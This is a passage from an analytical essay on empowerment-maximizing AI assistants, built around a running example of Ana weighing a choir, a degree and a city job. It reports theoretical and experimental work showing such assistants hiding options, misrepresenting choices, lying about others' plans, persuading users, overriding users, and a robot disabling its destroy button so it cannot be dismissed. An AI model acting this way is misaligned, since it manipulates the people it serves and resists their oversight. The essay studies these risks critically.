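Money scores well because people can convert it into many other things. How quickly the score rises depends on what the model allows money to buy. In a model with eight different purchases at the same price, each available once, a person who can afford one has nine possible results, including buying nothing, which gives 3.2 bits of channel capacity. Enough money for two purchases gives 37 results and 5.2 bits. Enough for four gives 7.3 bits, and enough for all eight gives 8. Doubling the money from four purchases to eight therefore adds less than one bit, and any further money adds nothing.

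Heitzig and Potham suggest in a footnote that power in bits could plausibly rise in proportion to money if a person can pay others to make independent choices in their favour. Ten employees who each carry out one yes-or-no instruction give their employer 1,024 possible results, or ten bits, and an eleventh employee adds one more bit. On that model the assistant would have reason to keep raising a rich person's income, whereas in the example of the eight purchases it would have no such reason once the person could afford them all. The general definition of power is compatible with both models, so the premise that power rises with money is much stronger for poor people than for rich ones.

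Spending usually lowers the score. Someone who can afford two of the eight things and buys one has eight possible results left, so their capacity falls from 5.2 bits to 3, and it falls further if they buy both. In the discussion under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell agrees that a long-term empowerment objective favours saving and investing over spending. But Cannell thinks most examples of spending power convert one kind of power into another, as when money spent on an evening with friends strengthens the friendships. Cannell's example of a real sacrifice of power for pleasure is an expensive meal eaten alone. A model would treat Ana's donation to the choir as a conversion if it includes anything she could do with a thriving choir, and as a sacrifice if it doesn't.

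More options can reduce goal-attainment power, because Heitzig and Potham's model of behaviour includes mistakes. In one of their examples, a person becomes less reliable at picking the option they want as the menu grows. If the person is ten times as likely to pick the right option as any given wrong one, the best menu has nine options. Each attainment is then 0.56, and the sum of their squares is 2.8. With a hundred options the sum falls to 0.84, which is less than the 1 that a single certain option would give. An assistant that maximized channel capacity would offer as many options as possible, since that formula doesn't include mistakes in choosing. So goal-attainment power may stop rising with money when the money brings more options than the person can reliably choose among.

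### Why channel capacity may not rise with money

Ana has no realistic way to find the keystrokes that would give her billions in cryptocurrency. But channel capacity is calculated over every possible way of choosing her actions, including ways that happen to produce the right sequence. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points out that on a naive version of the measure, this wealth is essentially hers already. It counts as no less accessible than the money in her bank account if getting either one takes about the same amount of typing.

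If the model already counts the results of having billions as results Ana can bring about, a better salary adds few new ones, and an assistant that maximizes capacity has little reason to push her towards the city job. This problem arises when the model includes individual keystrokes and the horizon is long enough to type the sequence. It doesn't arise for a walker on a grid with five possible moves, or in a model that treats "take the job" as a single action and leaves out typing.

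Cannell suggests counting only the states a person can probably reach. The model would have to treat the person's mind as having limited computing power, so that entering a password they can't work out doesn't count as an available action. Cannell also notes that nobody can calculate exact channel capacity over long horizons, and that practical approximations may reduce the problem to varying degrees.

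*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) uses a simpler restriction. It defines "feasible empowerment" as the capacity that remains when the calculation includes only action sequences that fit an initial budget. If the budget is money, savings matter again, because a richer person can carry out more sequences and may score higher. The budget wouldn't exclude the lucky keystrokes, though, because typing costs almost nothing.

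Goal-attainment power largely avoids the problem. If Ana wanted the billions and typed at random, her chance of getting them would be close to zero, and the square of that chance would be even smaller. Her wages would count because they would change what she could do.

Options that are of no use to anyone can also raise channel capacity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an assistant that chooses between two set-ups for a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. Their version of the measure counts the whole path as well as the final state. In the first set-up, the person has seven switches that don't affect any of the goals. At each step they can flip one switch or leave them all alone, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. In the second, the person can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or never, which makes 13 histories,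 or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes capacity chooses the switches, even though they leave every goal out of reach.

Such an assistant might fill Ana's house with gadgets rather than push her towards money. People's goals are less detailed than the world. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, people care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle is. The more of this detail a model includes, the more capacity a person can gain without getting richer or closer to what they want.

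The two measures also disagree when every outcome is a possible goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this kind, each with 50 situations in which a person chose among eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities. They compared channel capacity with a quantity that rises with goal-attainment power, using an exponent of 1. The average rank correlation was 0.58, which means the two measures ranked a pair of situations in the same order about four times in five. Making every outcome a possible goal favoured agreement, so evidence that one measure rises with a good such as money is weak evidence that the other does.

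### Degrees

A degree helps with only some goals, so its score depends heavily on which goals are on the list. In Ana's example, the degree adds 0.45 to the sum for each of the four goals it helps with, while the job adds 0.21 for each of nine. If only one goal on the list required management training, the degree's sum would fall to 0.97, below the choir's. With two such goals, it would be 1.42, above the choir's. Money's score depends less on the list, as long as money helps with every goal in the model.

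Legal requirements can make a degree score especially well. Someone without a medical licence has an attainment of zero for practising surgery, and under Heitzig and Potham's axioms a goal the person can't reach adds nothing to the sum. If medical school raises that attainment to 0.7, it adds 0.49. A rule that reserves a job for graduates therefore lowers the score of people without the degree, which raises the degree's measured value even if the training teaches nothing the job requires.

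The delay affects the score in two ways. One discount factor reduces the value of goals that would take a person longer to reach, as in the table. Heitzig and Potham use a second factor to set how much the assistant counts the person's power in later years. A student may have little money and a fixed timetable for three years and more power afterwards. If this second factor is 0.8 per year, the time after the degree carries about half the total weight, and if it is 0.95, around 85%. Heitzig and Potham also choose a version of the formula in which years of high power don't fully make up for years of low power, which counts against a degree that keeps the student poor while studying.

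With a fixed horizon of two years, channel capacity registers a three-year degree only as a period with less money and free time.

Part of a degree's value is knowledge, which a measure of power counts only if it represents what the person knows. Salge and colleagues distinguish the empowerment of an agent that knows the state of the world from that of one that doesn't. For example, pushing a lever one way opens a gate and pushing it the other way closes it, but the directions are set at random each day. A person who can't tell which direction opens the gate that day has zero bits of empowerment, because neither makes it more likely to open, while someone who can tell has one bit. If the assistant's model assumes that Ana already knows everything relevant, a course that teaches her to read accounts raises her score only through the certificate.

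### Connections and status

Cannell expects agents that seek empowerment to seek social status and influence, because much of what a person can achieve depends on other people. How much status and influence affect the score depends on how the model represents other people's responses. An employee who reliably carries out any one of eight instructions can add up to three bits to the employer's channel capacity, while one who responds at random adds none.

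Goal-attainment power works similarly. Suppose several goals on the list require the village hall, and Ana is friends with the official who allocates it. If the model gives everyone a 50% chance of getting the hall, the friendship doesn't affect her score. If it gives friends a 90% chance, her attainment for each goal that depends only on the hall rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The square of her attainment rises from 0.25 to 0.81, which adds 0.56 per goal, more than the degree adds for each goal it helps with.

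Heitzig and Potham average other people's behaviour over all the goals those people might have. This works well for acquaintances with general influence, such as an official or a wealthy relative, but less well for Ana's fellow singers. The singers are valuable to her mainly because they want the same thing she does, and averaging over their possible goals removes most of that value unless the model also includes their habits. The measure may therefore undervalue the connections that matter most to a particular goal, while fully counting people who could help with almost anything.

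Like connections, status adds to a person's power because others are more likely to cooperate with someone they respect, so a title that changes nobody's behaviour adds nothing. The theory covers status only partially, because Heitzig and Potham say that they did not investigate how one person can influence another's attainments and power, and much of what people mean by status is that kind of influence. Status is also partly a ranking, so assistants that tried to raise it for everyone in the village would largely cancel out each other's efforts.

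### Health

Health keeps a person able to act, so it affects nearly every goal. If an illness halved all of Ana's attainments, her sum would fall to a quarter and she would lose two bits, twice the gap between the choir and the city job. A treatment that raised every attainment by 10% would add about 0.28 bits whichever option she took, so the ranking of the three options would not change. It would also raise the choir's chance of survival. Of the goods on the list, health is the least likely to come at the expense of a particular end, although spending time and money on it can still do so.

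Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, which gives an agent that maximizes its own empowerment a reason to stay alive. For an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment, this works only if its model makes the person's actions depend on their body. Cannell warns that the simple formula implicitly places the agent outside the world, always able to produce any sequence of actions. An assistant with such a model would calculate the same empowerment for Ana next year whether or not she had recovered from a stroke, so it would have no reason to remind her to take her blood pressure tablets.

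Many effects of health come late, so an assistant that discounts the future only slightly would push much harder for exercise and against smoking than one that discounts it heavily. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, an effect thirty years away counts for about 4% of its full value, compared with about 74% for a factor of 0.99.

Protecting health can also conflict with giving a person more options now. A motorbike lets Ana reach more places but may injure her. Heitzig and Potham hypothesize, without a formal analysis, that their assistant would weigh the immediate gain in power against the possible later loss, and would provide something dangerous only if it estimates that the person will most probably not come to harm. Its decision would depend on its estimate of how Ana rides and would not take into account how much she enjoys riding.

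## How an assistant could push a person toward these goods

An assistant that scores money or a degree highly pushes a person toward it only when it acts on that score. It can do this in four ways: getting the goods for the person, choosing which options the person sees, giving advice, or changing what the person wants. Whether each one helps maximize the person's power depends largely on how the assistant expects the person to behave.

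In Heitzig and Potham's model, what a person does depends on their possible goal and on past events, including what the assistant has already done. The assistant can therefore influence what Ana does without knowing what she wants.

In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, the person sometimes follows habits and social norms. Otherwise they weigh their options and usually pick a good one. They rely on beliefs about other people that may be wrong, and they assume that the assistant will do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose this last assumption because it gives the assistant a reason to make binding promises. They don't claim that people are this suspicious.

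### Getting the goods for the person

This route requires the least from the person. If an assistant negotiates a lower rent for Ana, she gets closer to every goal that money helps with and doesn't get further from any other. Her power increases on any measure that counts money.

Jacob Cannell welcomes an AI that brings people wealth, health and status. In the discussion under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell argues that the best plan for maximizing a measure of a person's power becomes equivalent to the best plan for their true values as the discount factor approaches 1, meaning that future rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Cannell thinks this holds for a wide class of values, so the AI wouldn't need to know which ones a person has.

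The theorems of Turner and colleagues show only that most shuffled versions of a goal favour keeping more options open, which is weaker than the claim that one plan suits nearly all goals. If the choir would close without Ana and nobody could restart it, leaving for the city is a bad plan for her however patient she is, and her case is a counterexample to the stronger claim.

An assistant can earn or save money for Ana, but she has to get a degree, exercise and make friends herself, which takes her time. An assistant that pushes her toward these three has to use one of the other routes.

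An assistant that serves many people would also do much less for the powerful. Under the setting Heitzig and Potham chose in 2025, one more bit of power counts 512 times as much for someone with one bit as for someone with ten. Such an assistant would put most of its effort into getting money for people with few options, for whom the case for money is strongest.

### Choosing which options the person sees

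An assistant that doesn't know a person's goal can still let them choose among several kinds of help. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot with a limited number of buttons. The robot chooses the set of plans that best covers the possible goals, and labels each button with a plan it promises to carry out. The person then presses the button that best suits their goal.

Suppose an assistant can offer Ana only two of her three options. Using the invented attainments from before, and assuming she always picks the better option for her goal, the sums of squares are:

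- degree and city job: 3.37
- choir and city job: 3.06
- choir and degree: 2.97

The assistant leaves out the choir because it is the best option for only one of the ten possible goals. If it could offer three options, it would offer all of them, for a sum of 4.02.

If Ana makes mistakes, the assistant may leave out the choir even when it has room for it, because for nine of the ten goals the choir only adds a wrong option she might pick. When she is ten times as likely to pick the right option as any given wrong one, offering all three still scores higher than leaving out the choir (3.31 against 3.13). When she is only five times as likely, leaving it out scores higher (2.94 against 2.85).

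These sums cover only the moment of choice. If Ana then commits to the choir, her sum falls to 1.17 and stays there, and an assistant that gives weight to her later power takes this into account. In Heitzig and Potham's long-term formula, with its adjustable settings at 1, each period contributes minus one divided by that period's sum. If Ana again makes no mistakes, leaving out the choir lowers the contribution by 0.048 in the period when she chooses. It raises the contribution by an average of 0.042 in every later period, because the assistant treats the ten goals as equally likely and so assigns a one-in-ten chance to her choosing the choir. Leaving it out increases the discounted total if the assistant's discount factor is above about 0.53 per period, so even an assistant that discounts the future fairly heavily would do it.

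Heitzig and Potham are more optimistic. They expect their assistant to ask for confirmation before it carries out an irreversible order, but to obey eventually, since otherwise the person could never reach the goal behind the order. In their example, the person makes a mistake one time in ten and has a discount factor of 0.99. Asking for one confirmation raises the discounted chance of the right result from 0.89 to 0.96, and a second lowers it slightly. But this assistant can only choose how many times to ask before it obeys, and it gives no weight to the person's power in later periods. The example therefore doesn't show that a patient assistant would help Ana commit to the choir.

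Planning further ahead can also make an assistant less obstructive. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant with a short planning horizon blocked the agent it was helping from entering a tunnel with few options. With a longer horizon, the assistant moved aside and let the agent reach the reward at the end. A longer horizon helps when low power is temporary, but it works against Ana because her score stays low for as long as she stays with the choir.

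An assistant may also stop the person from getting rid of it. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings it disables the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently end the robot's help. In one numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves the pause button enabled only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. By the same logic, an assistant that has made Ana richer has a reason to make itself hard to dismiss.

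### Advice, and what people believe about each other

Advice can work in Heitzig and Potham's model because past events, including conversations, affect behaviour. They expect, but haven't proved, that the assistant would share useful information and teach skills. It has a reason to teach because skills can increase the person's power as the formula measures it. In the earlier example of a menu with nine options, suppose practice makes the person twenty times as likely to pick the right option as any given wrong one, up from ten times. Their attainment rises from 0.56 to 0.71 for every goal, which adds 0.73 bits of power.

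Explaining also scores higher than instructing at the moment of choice. If the assistant explains what each of Ana's options is good for, and she uses the explanation without error, her sum is 4.02. If it tells her to take the city job, and she would obey no matter what her goal was, her sum is 2.34. Instructing scores higher only if she is a poor judge. For example, if she is just twice as likely to pick the right option as either wrong one, explaining gives 2.11.

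But an assistant could also explain the degree and the job fairly while making the choir sound worse than it is. If Ana believes the assistant, this has the same effect as leaving the choir off the list, so the assistant would also prefer it when the discount factor is above 0.53. The advice would look like an explanation, and Ana would still feel she had made up her own mind.

Cannell accepts that an empowering AI would use persuasion. The essay asks whether such an AI would try to make people more productive and less interested in games and socializing, and Cannell answers yes and no. It describes using "some clever words to influence humans" as a fairly easy way to move them toward greater future power. An AI system needs few resources to talk, and talking is the main thing a chatbot can do.

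Some advice consists of predictions, which can be self-fulfilling. If an assistant tells the singers that their choir will probably fold within two years, a few may leave, and the choir may well fold as a result. The assistant could then recommend the city job to Ana without having told her anything false. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a model used to make decisions will sometimes have to make such predictions. They suggest that counterfactual questions might help, which could mean asking what would happen if nobody heard the prediction.

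They also warn that their assistant might deliberately give people false beliefs about each other. The formula scores what people attain and has no term for whether their beliefs are true, so deception raises the score whenever accurate expectations would lead people to a worse result. Suppose thirty families could restore the village hall together, but each will help only if it expects most of the others to, and none expects that. An assistant could tell every family that the rest have signed up, and if they all believed it, they would all help and the hall would be restored.

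Few people would object strongly to that lie. But an assistant could also exaggerate how many of Ana's fellow singers are about to leave, or how many of her colleagues are retraining. Under its formula, exaggerating would be the better choice if her changed plans raised power overall. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. That defence works only if total power is the right thing to increase, and the worry about Ana's choir is that it isn't.

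As a possible remedy, they suggest penalizing any gap between what people believe others will do and what the assistant's model predicts. This would discourage lies about both the singers and the colleagues. It wouldn't cover false claims about other things, such as how much a management degree adds to a salary.

### Changing what the person wants

In Heitzig and Potham's model, the assistant gains nothing by changing Ana's goals. In their 2025 version, a person's goal may change at any time, every possible goal is equally likely, and nothing the assistant does changes those probabilities. If it persuaded Ana to care about her salary instead of the choir, her ten attainments and their weights would stay the same.

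Habits are less well protected. Suppose the model classes Ana's evenings at rehearsal as a habit that she follows half the time, whatever her goal. Her attainment for each of the nine other goals is 0.2 when she follows the habit and 0.5 when she doesn't, which averages 0.35. Her attainment for the choir is 0.9 either way. The sum of squares is 1.91. If the assistant removes the habit, the sum rises to 3.06, a gain of 0.68 bits. The choir's figure stays at 0.9 because the model assumes that if Ana wanted the choir to survive, she would go to rehearsals on purpose. In reality, the habit may be a large part of how she cares about the choir. But even if breaking it lowered the choir's figure to 0.5, the sum would be 2.5, which is still higher than 1.91.

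The 2022 debate under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* was about a much more capable AI, one that could change people's values directly. Charlie Steiner compared a person's changing values to water running downhill, where some settles in a nearby pond and some joins a river that flows to the ocean. Steiner worried about the ocean because "too many rivers all lead to it", so whoever reaches it has forgotten where they started. An AI that aimed only to make someone powerful would not consider what they would use the power for. It would even oppose their using it, because that might use it up. The person who best fit its aim would want power as an end in itself. Steiner concluded that the AI would turn an ordinary human and a sadist into the same kind of person.

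Steven Byrnes agreed with Steiner and compared two cases. In the first, an AI spends Monday gathering resources and on Tuesday gives them to a person to use for the rest of their life. In the second, it spends Monday making the person hungrier for power, so that from Tuesday on they are better at gathering resources themselves. Byrnes thought the first was good and the second bad, but couldn't see how the formula would distinguish them. Byrnes also rejected the idea that fun and status are only means to power. People want to have fun for its own sake, so an AI that pursues only their power isn't pursuing what they want for themselves.

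Cannell made three main replies:

- An AI that surpasses humans would be better at generating wealth than any person it could remake, so it would do the work itself.
- It would have no incentive to change anyone's long-term values, because it would be increasing their ability to achieve those values, whatever they are.
- It would have to preserve the person's identity, because it can't calculate someone's future power without finding that same person in the future it predicts.

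Cannell also reversed Steiner's image, with the water flowing away from the ocean because the future branches. On this view, each person's path to power depends on where they start.

The reply about wealth answers only part of the objection. A capable AI does have little reason to make Ana a more ambitious earner, but Steiner also worried about spending. Spending lowers a person's channel capacity, which measures what they could do, whether or not they want to do it. The AI can therefore keep channel capacity high by making the person reluctant to spend, wherever the money comes from. Cannell concedes that the objective favours saving and proposes adding a model of people's short-term wants. The reply also assumes that the AI can earn money. A chatbot that can only talk can't earn money for the person, so it has to rely on persuasion. Nor does the reply apply to a degree or to fitness, since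 the person has to do the work.

The claim about long-term values is correct for Heitzig and Potham's assistant, apart from the loophole for habits, because their model leaves out how people come to want things. An assistant that predicted Ana's spending from her actual wants would expect her to give money to the choir. It could then raise her expected power by making her care less about the choir. Cannell also grants that an AI might have an incentive to change a person's discount rate to match its own, but considers this a minor change. It could be serious for Ana, because if she becomes willing to put off anything to have more options later, she may keep wanting the choir to survive but never get round to helping it.

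Steiner's later comments raised a broader concern, that the AI would erase the effect of a person's goals on the world. It might do so by changing the goals, depending on its design. An assistant that leaves the choir out of Ana's options has this effect without changing her values. Cannell replied that this wouldn't happen, because an AI seeking to increase someone's power would also give them power over itself. But the example of the two buttons shows that a power-maximizing robot can have good reason to withhold that kind of power.

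Steiner objected that the AI would treat identity as a constraint and look for the most powerful future being that still passes as the same person by whatever test it uses. Cannell's reply does seem to rule out replacing someone outright, but it offers little protection against smaller changes, because people change their interests all the time without becoming someone else. If Ana spends ten years in the city and gradually stops caring about choirs, she will still be Ana by any ordinary test.

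## What experiments with empowerment-maximizing assistants have found

Steiner and Cannell were arguing about an AI far more capable than any assistant yet built to increase a person's power. The existing assistants move blocks, steady a spacecraft in a video game, pass onions around a simulated kitchen and complete lines of code. Most of them helped a simulated person. In most of the tasks, an obstacle blocked the person's goal, so gaining options also helped the person reach it. The tests most relevant to Ana's case are the few in which reaching the goal meant having fewer options.

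### When the goal is behind an obstacle

Du and colleagues placed a simulated person on a grid, surrounded by blocks too heavy for the person to move. A helper could shift the blocks but wasn't told which square the person was heading for. It sampled possible moves, counted the different arrangements of person and blocks that could result, and acted to make that number large. The person reached the goal in all 100 trials, whether they started in a corner or in the centre.

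A goal-inferring helper that chose between two candidate goals, one of them correct, succeeded every time, as the empowering helper did, and was faster. Starting from the centre, the person needed an average of 2.6 steps with the goal-inferring helper and 4.8 with the empowering one. But when the goal-inferring helper treated every square as a possible goal, it succeeded in only half the trials from the centre. In the failures, it pushed a block onto the square the person wanted to reach. The person then stood waiting next to the block, which gave the helper no further clue about the goal.

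In a 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested goal-attainment power on a similar grid. A locked door separated the person from their goal, and only the robot could fetch the key. The robot counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Opening the door put more squares within the person's reach and took none away, so it resembles the tax refund that Ana can spend on her choir.

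Franzmeyer and colleagues tested helpers in two games. In the first, two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to eat it. A helper that maximized the choices available to its partner did about as well as one that received the partner's own reward. In the second, a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often when the helpers maximized the leader's choices than when they trained on the leader's actual reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that this is because the measure of choice gives feedback at every step, while captures are rare. Tag is also an especially favourable test, because a fleeing agent needs escape routes.

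In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found that an assistant that empowered one user reduced a bystander's control in 27% to 56% of randomly generated grids, depending on what the assistant could do.

### The lander that hovered

Du and colleagues also tested their approach on 20 real people, who played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot shared the controls. It received the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. It changed an input only when it rated that input worse than the best available one by more than a set margin.

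The copilot learned from the score

R = R(game) + c × E(player)

Here R(game) is the game's own reward, E(player) is an estimate of the player's empowerment, and c sets how much empowerment counts. The game's reward depended on landing between the flags, so the copilot was also rewarded for reaching a goal it couldn't see and wasn't a pure empowerment maximizer.

Channel capacity takes too long to compute while someone is playing, so Du and colleagues used a rough proxy. From each state they simulated ten runs of random actions and took the variance of the lander's final positions, which is high when the runs end far apart.

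Spread can fall even as the number of options grows. Someone who can reach only positions 0 and 10 has one bit of empowerment, and choosing between them at random gives a variance of 25. If they could reach every whole number from 0 to 10, their empowerment would rise to about 3.5 bits, but the variance of a random choice would fall to 10. The proxy would also rise where gusts of wind scattered the lander, even though wind gives the player no control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy assumes equal noise everywhere.

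Even so, with c at 0.001, players landed successfully in 33% of games, compared with 17% when the copilot had trained on the game's reward alone. Each player played 50 games with each copilot and didn't know how the two differed. Players agreed more strongly that the empowering copilot made parts of the task easier. They also gave it a higher average rating for how much control they had, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the copilot kept the craft steadier but left them less control of the side thrusters, which most of them found manageable.

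When c was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. This is unsurprising given the proxy, because a craft in the air can drift to many places in the next few seconds, while one on the ground stays put. As an invented example, suppose that landing scores 100 points more than running out of time, and that hovering gives a variance of 20 at each of 1,000 steps. Without discounting, hovering adds 20,000 × c to the score. That is 20 points when c is 0.001, so landing is better, but hovering is better once c exceeds 0.005. On this account, the empowerment term counted against landing at every setting, and the game's reward outweighed it at the useful setting.

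In the 2022 discussion of Jacob Cannell's essay, Cannell and Stephen Zhao drew opposite conclusions from the hovering. Zhao took it as evidence that human empowerment is not safe to maximize, because at some point people want to commit to a decision and accept its consequences, even if they lose power. Examples are tourists who board a deep-sea submarine and environmental protesters who volunteer to be tied to a tree.

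Cannell replied that nearly every machine-learning system fails at some settings, and that this one helped at others. Cannell also thought the game was far too short for us to learn much from it about real life, because hovering maximizes power only in the near term. If the craft would crash when its fuel ran out, and the pilot could live for years after landing, landing safely would maximize the pilot's empowerment.

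Cannell is probably right about that longer game. But the copilot would then land because of what the pilot could do afterwards. If the pilot wanted to land somewhere with nothing else to do, looking further ahead would make the copilot more reluctant to do so.

The reply about settings has a bigger gap. Du and colleagues chose c by testing values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and keeping the one that performed best. They could do this because they knew the pilots were trying to land. An assistant that doesn't use a person's goal has no comparable measure of success for choosing c. If Ana's assistant weighted her options too heavily, the problem wouldn't show up in its own score.

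### How far ahead to look

Zhao doubted that designers could easily choose the right horizon either. An assistant with too short a horizon is short-sighted, and one with too long a horizon never lets anyone spend their money. Franzmeyer and colleagues had already compared horizons in the tunnel experiment. In that experiment, the leader can reach the apple at the far end without help, and the helper can only do harm, by standing in the entrance.

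Each estimate of the leader's choices looked 1, 3 or 12 steps ahead, and the discount factor on later estimates was 0.1 or 0.7. The helper that blocked the entrance had a short horizon and a discount factor of 0.7. With the same discount factor and a long horizon, the helper stayed clear of the entrance.

Making the helper patient therefore did not help on its own. A helper that counts the leader's future but scores each future moment only by the next move or so does better by keeping the leader in the open, where more moves are available.

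Du and colleagues' method did the opposite in the same tunnel. It left the entrance clear with a horizon of 1 and blocked it with horizons of 3 and 12. In another layout, the helper had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the leader, and Du's method did so only with a horizon of 3. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that these results come from the method's proxy, which mixes the helper's own options with the leader's. Whatever the cause, a longer horizon stopped one method from blocking the tunnel but led the other to block it, which weakens Cannell's case that the problem is too short a horizon.

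The helper in the experiment also had an advantage that an assistant helping a stranger would lack. It estimated where the leader could end up from how the leader behaves, and the leader had already learned to go for the apple. So the leader's goal influenced the score, even though the helper never had access to that goal.

### Options estimated from what people actually do

Estimating people's options from their behaviour can give too low a figure when they have a settled purpose. For the apple and tag games, Franzmeyer and colleagues measured choice by how unpredictable the leader's next move was. A leader that is equally likely to go in any of four directions scores two bits. A leader that heads for its goal 97% of the time, and in each other direction 1% of the time, scores only 0.24 bits, even though all four directions are open to it.

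*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses a version of empowerment called effective empowerment, which also depends on how the person actually behaves. It is the information that the person's current action carries about a randomly chosen later state, with nearer states more likely to be chosen. With a discount factor of 0.99, that state is about 100 steps ahead on average.

The method trains two predictors of the later state, one that is given the person's action and one that isn't. The helper's reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to the state that followed. If the first predictor gave that state a probability of 1/2 and the second gave it 1/4, the reward is one bit. A standard learning algorithm then trains the helper to maximize this reward over time. Because the predictors learn from experience, the method doesn't need a hand-written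 model of the world or simulations of random runs from every state.

On Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks, the new method ended up doing about as well as theirs. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better than their method, which did worse than a helper that moved at random. The next experiment used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook trained by imitation. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

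| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | **72.0** | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | **8.4** | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | **91.3** | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one episode in the ring-shaped kitchen, the helper waited for the cook to put an onion into a pot and then added another to the same pot. A helper trying to finish dishes might have gone to a second pot that was nearly full. Here, maximizing empowerment led the helper to support what the cook was already doing rather than draw the cook away from it.

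The paper still names conflict between empowerment and the person's goal as perhaps the main safety risk, especially where pursuing the goal limits what the person can do later. Its example is a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, which is no reason for an assistant to hinder them. None of the paper's tasks limits later choices in this way, since a cook who delivers one dish can start the next. The experiments also involved no real people, which the paper lists as a limitation.

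Effective empowerment has its own problem with commitment. If Ana goes to rehearsal every Thursday without exception, the fact that she went gives the first predictor no advantage over the second, so the measure gives her choice zero bits. An assistant that maximized this measure would have some reason to prefer Thursdays on which Ana might do any of several things.

### Stopping where the programmer has a choice

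Ellis and colleagues trained a coding assistant that types only the predictable parts of a program. They reason that typing what anyone could guess gives a programmer little influence over the program.

To train the assistant, the researchers took 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution, and cut every solution at a random point. The assistant learned to write the text that came after the cut, for as long as a language model assigned the whole stretch a probability above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, about the value used in the simulated tests, and the next four tokens (words or pieces of words) have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.4. The first three have a combined probability of 0.91, but the fourth lowers it to 0.36, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

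In those tests, another language model played the programmer on 554 contest problems. It could accept or reject each suggestion and then add some code. Ellis and colleagues report that their assistant raised this programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained on the same kind of data without the stopping rule.

Their detailed results are less dramatic. They tried six pairings of assistant and simulated programmer. The stopping rule raised the success rate by 31% to 191%, with an average of about 107%, compared with an assistant trained to write the next 20 tokens. In the pairing with the largest rise, the rate went from 9.7% to 28.2%. But the same assistant without any extra training reached 17.0%, so part of that rise is due to training having made the baseline worse. The stopping rule still beat every alternative in all six pairings.

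Ellis and colleagues then gave 18 people two assistants, their own and an untrained one that wrote at most 20 tokens at a time. They lowered the threshold to about 0.06, which allows bolder guesses. Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use the new assistant. It made fewer suggestions than the other (about 208 per person, against 333), but people accepted a larger share of them (8.1%, against 6.2%) and deleted less of what they had accepted. These figures don't measure whether people solved more problems.

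Handing back control in this way is quite different from accumulating resources. The assistant types only what it expects the programmer to write anyway, and its only decision is where to stop. It never compares two programs by how much freedom each would leave the programmer later. The method's calculation covers only the programmer's next action, so it assigns no value to building up a stock of useful things. An assistant that accumulated resources might turn a short script for one spreadsheet into a general library for any spreadsheet, because the library would help with more future programs.

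A similar assistant for Ana would fill in the form to book the village hall and stop at the question of whether the choir should commit to another year. It would have no reason to bring up a management degree. She might still object if it took over predictable tasks she likes doing herself, such as writing to the singers each week.

### No money in the test worlds

None of these environments contains money, a career or a reputation. The blocks, apples and onions matter only to the task at hand, and the closest thing to a general-purpose good is Heitzig and Potham's key, which opens a single door. The hovering lander and the blocked tunnel are therefore evidence that these assistants steer toward options. Whether an assistant would steer anyone toward wealth or credentials depends on how those goods give people options in the real world.

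Some evidence on resources comes from agents trained to increase their own empowerment, not a person's. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's empowerment as the number of skills it can carry out from its current state, and train it to reach states that are good starting points for many skills. They wanted to produce behaviour that theory had long predicted but experiments had rarely shown, including gathering resources, changing the environment and staying alive. Their agents built a house in Crafter, a survival game.

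This supports the second premise, that measures of power rise with general-purpose goods, at least in a world where wood and stone are useful for many things. It doesn't test the third premise, because Ji and colleagues' agents had no user to steer. A direct test would need a game with something like coins, a player who wants one thing that coins do little to help them get, and an assistant that can earn coins only by using up the player's time.

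Results for one measure may not carry over to another. In the random environments that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated, the measures they compared ranked the same situation first only about half the time, though this is far better than chance with 50 situations to choose from. An assistant acts on its first choice, so two assistants with different measures would often steer the same person toward different situations.

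Of these measures, goal-attainment power has the most developed theory but very little experimental evidence. Heitzig and Potham (2026) work through small examples mathematically and leave empirical validation to a companion paper, which is also meant to show how to estimate the measure in worlds too large for exact calculation. They say an assessment with real people in large, safety-critical settings is crucially needed.

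## What today's chatbots advise about money, careers and education

Many people already ask chatbots for advice about their own lives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyses a random sample of a million conversations with the company's chatbot from March and April 2026. Counting each user only once left about 639,000 conversations, and in roughly 6% of these the user asked what they personally should do, such as whether to take a job. Health accounted for 27% of these advice conversations, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%.

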